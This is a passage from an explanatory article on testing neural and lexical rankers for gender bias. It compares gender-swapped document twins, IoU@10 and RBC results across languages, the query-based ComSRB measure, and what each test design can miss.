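The profiles cover 134 occupations, and opposite preferences in different occupations could also cancel out. Even without any preference for one gender, large shifts are a problem for a freelancer whose place in the results depends on a few word endings.

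Most of the movement happens far below the results that a client would read, so Jouanneau and colleagues use IoU@10 for the visible part of the list. But that measure is probably based on few cases. With 669 twins in five languages, each language has about 134, or 3.3% of the profiles. The 200 briefs have 2,000 top-ten places in total, so the freelancers in one language would fill about 67 if they ranked as well as everyone else. The number could be much smaller for French profiles if a model ranks them low. An IoU@10 of 0.20 could in principle come from five cases.

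The results also depend on the type of query. For E5 (large) in French, RBC was −0.56 on the short searches and −0.96 on the briefs. Qwen3 leaned slightly towards feminine forms in French and Spanish on the short searches, but towards masculine forms on the briefs. A freelancer platform would therefore have to test a model on the kind of search its clients use.

These results do not suggest that accurate rankers have to be biased, even though gender and relevance are entangled in attention heads. Arctic Embed (v2, l) was the most accurate model on the briefs, with an nDCG of 0.72 for the top ten, and its RBC was within 0.12 of zero in all three languages with grammatical gender. The wording still affected its rankings, moving profiles by 113 to 121 places on average.

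### When stability means that a model cannot read the text

Jouanneau and colleagues warn against trusting the stability of the three older Arctic models in French, Spanish and German. Their developers built them mainly for English, so they may not detect the gender marking. A model that cannot distinguish "desarrollador" from "desarrolladora", the masculine and feminine Spanish words for a developer, will treat the twins alike, but that is not evidence of fairness. After training on more Spanish text, the model might learn the difference and start to favor one form.

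The paper's example is Arctic Embed (s), which has a perfect IoU@10 in Spanish on the briefs. But it moved Spanish profiles by 100 places on average, so it did respond to the changed words. A simpler explanation for the perfect score is that very few of the Spanish twins came near the top ten. On the short searches, the model's IoU@10 in Spanish was 0.82.

The warning still applies to any test that counts an unchanged ranking as a good result, including the whole-collection swap. This is another reason to include some queries where gender matters. If a Spanish query is for a female developer and the model gives a document and its gender-swapped twin the same score, the model's stability on other queries is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

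The researchers add that "good results should not be read as evidence that a model is fair". The twins they compare differ only in grammatical gender, so a model could treat them identically and still penalize women's names or the career gaps that are more common among mothers. The test also leaves out non-binary people.

### Changing the query

Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, leave the documents unchanged and edit the query. Their measure, comparative search result bias (ComSRB), compares the results for a gender-neutral query with the results for its male and female versions. The neutral query's results are biased to the extent that they are closer to one version's results than to the other's.

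Suppose, for example, that the top ten for "nurse salary" shares six passages with the top ten for "female nurse salary" and two with the top ten for "male nurse salary". The overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2, so the results lean towards women by 0.4. Because of the ranker or the collection, a search about nurses works largely as a search about women.

The code published with the paper, *search result bias metrics*, includes 280 queries, 35 on each of eight topics. The queries are based on data from *Show me a "Male Nurse"!* (Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues, 2023), a study of how gender bias shows up in the way people word their searches. Ratz and colleagues added two gendered versions of each query, one that fits the stereotype and one that goes against it. They ran the queries over MS MARCO with bi-encoders and cross-encoders.

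The main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a passage is about men or women. Ratz and colleagues found that measures based on counting gendered words were highly sensitive to wording, and that ComSRB reduced this problem. It also avoids errors from rewriting passages, such as changing "Bachelor of Accountancy" to "Spinster of Accountancy".

However, *Measuring Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (Ratz, 2023) reports that irrelevant results affected the list comparisons more than they affected the word counts, although the word counts worked well only for some subjects. If a collection has few good answers about nurses' pay, the three lists will fill up with passages about other things, and whether those passages overlap may have nothing to do with gender.

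The thesis also compared this type of measure with two others, one based on how a model ranks selected documents and the other on the query's vector. Across five models, the results for whole searches and for selected documents had a high positive correlation, but within two of the models the correlation was negative or absent. A tester therefore can't assume that a model with little bias on one measure will have little on another.

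In another experiment, Ratz trained models on biased records of user behavior. Bias rose in 10 of 13 measurements, but only the measure based on selected documents showed a statistically significant effect. That measure may be more sensitive because the tester chooses the documents, so irrelevant results cannot affect it.

ComSRB does not show whether the ranker or the collection causes the lean. If most passages about chief executives are about men, even a ranker that ignores gender will probably return results for "ceo" that look more like those for "male ceo" than those for "female ceo". The measure is therefore closer to a test of whether results are balanced than of whether the ranker ignores gender. Comparing two rankers on the same collection helps, because the collection cannot explain a difference between them.

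The gendered query may also retrieve the wrong passages. People seldom write "female nurse" just because a nurse is a woman. BM25 would search for the word "female" and miss a passage that refers to the nurse only as "she". A neural ranker may make the connection, but its results could still change depending on whether the query says "female nurse" or "woman nurse".

A tester who wants to check indifference on gendered queries can swap the query and the collection together. If $q'$ is the swapped query, the requirement becomes

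$$R(q,C)=R(q',C')$$

The results for "who was the king of ancient rome" in the original collection should match those for "who was the queen of ancient rome" in the swapped one. BM25 passes this test if every replacement exchanges one word for one word, because "queen" is then as common in the swapped collection as "king" was in the original. Neural rankers may have learned that Rome had kings, so a mismatch in their results may reflect this historical fact rather than gender bias.

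Changing only the query has a large practical advantage because it requires no inside access to the search engine. Anyone can type three versions of a query into Google, but nobody outside the company can swap the gendered words in its collection. The code by Ratz and colleagues includes a small experiment on real search engines. Swapping one document takes more access, because the tester has to add the new version to the collection or obtain the model that scores it.

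| Design | What changes | What stays the same | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, as in the 2024 experiment | Gendered terms in every passage | The query and the ranker | Does the order depend on which passages are about men and which are about women? | A bonus that every candidate shares, or a preference for neutral text |
| One passage, compared by score, as in Chen and colleagues | Gendered words in one passage | The query, the ranker and the rest of the passage | Does the ranker score the men's, women's and neutral versions differently? | Whether the difference would change any ranking |
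| One document, compared by rank, as in Jouanneau and colleagues | Gender marking in one profile | The query, the ranker and all competitors | Would this person rank higher or lower with the other gender marking? | A change in score too small to pass a competitor |
| The query, as in Ratz and colleagues | Gendered words in the query | The ranker and the whole collection | Are the results for a neutral query more like those for men or those for women? | Whether the ranker or the collection causes the lean |
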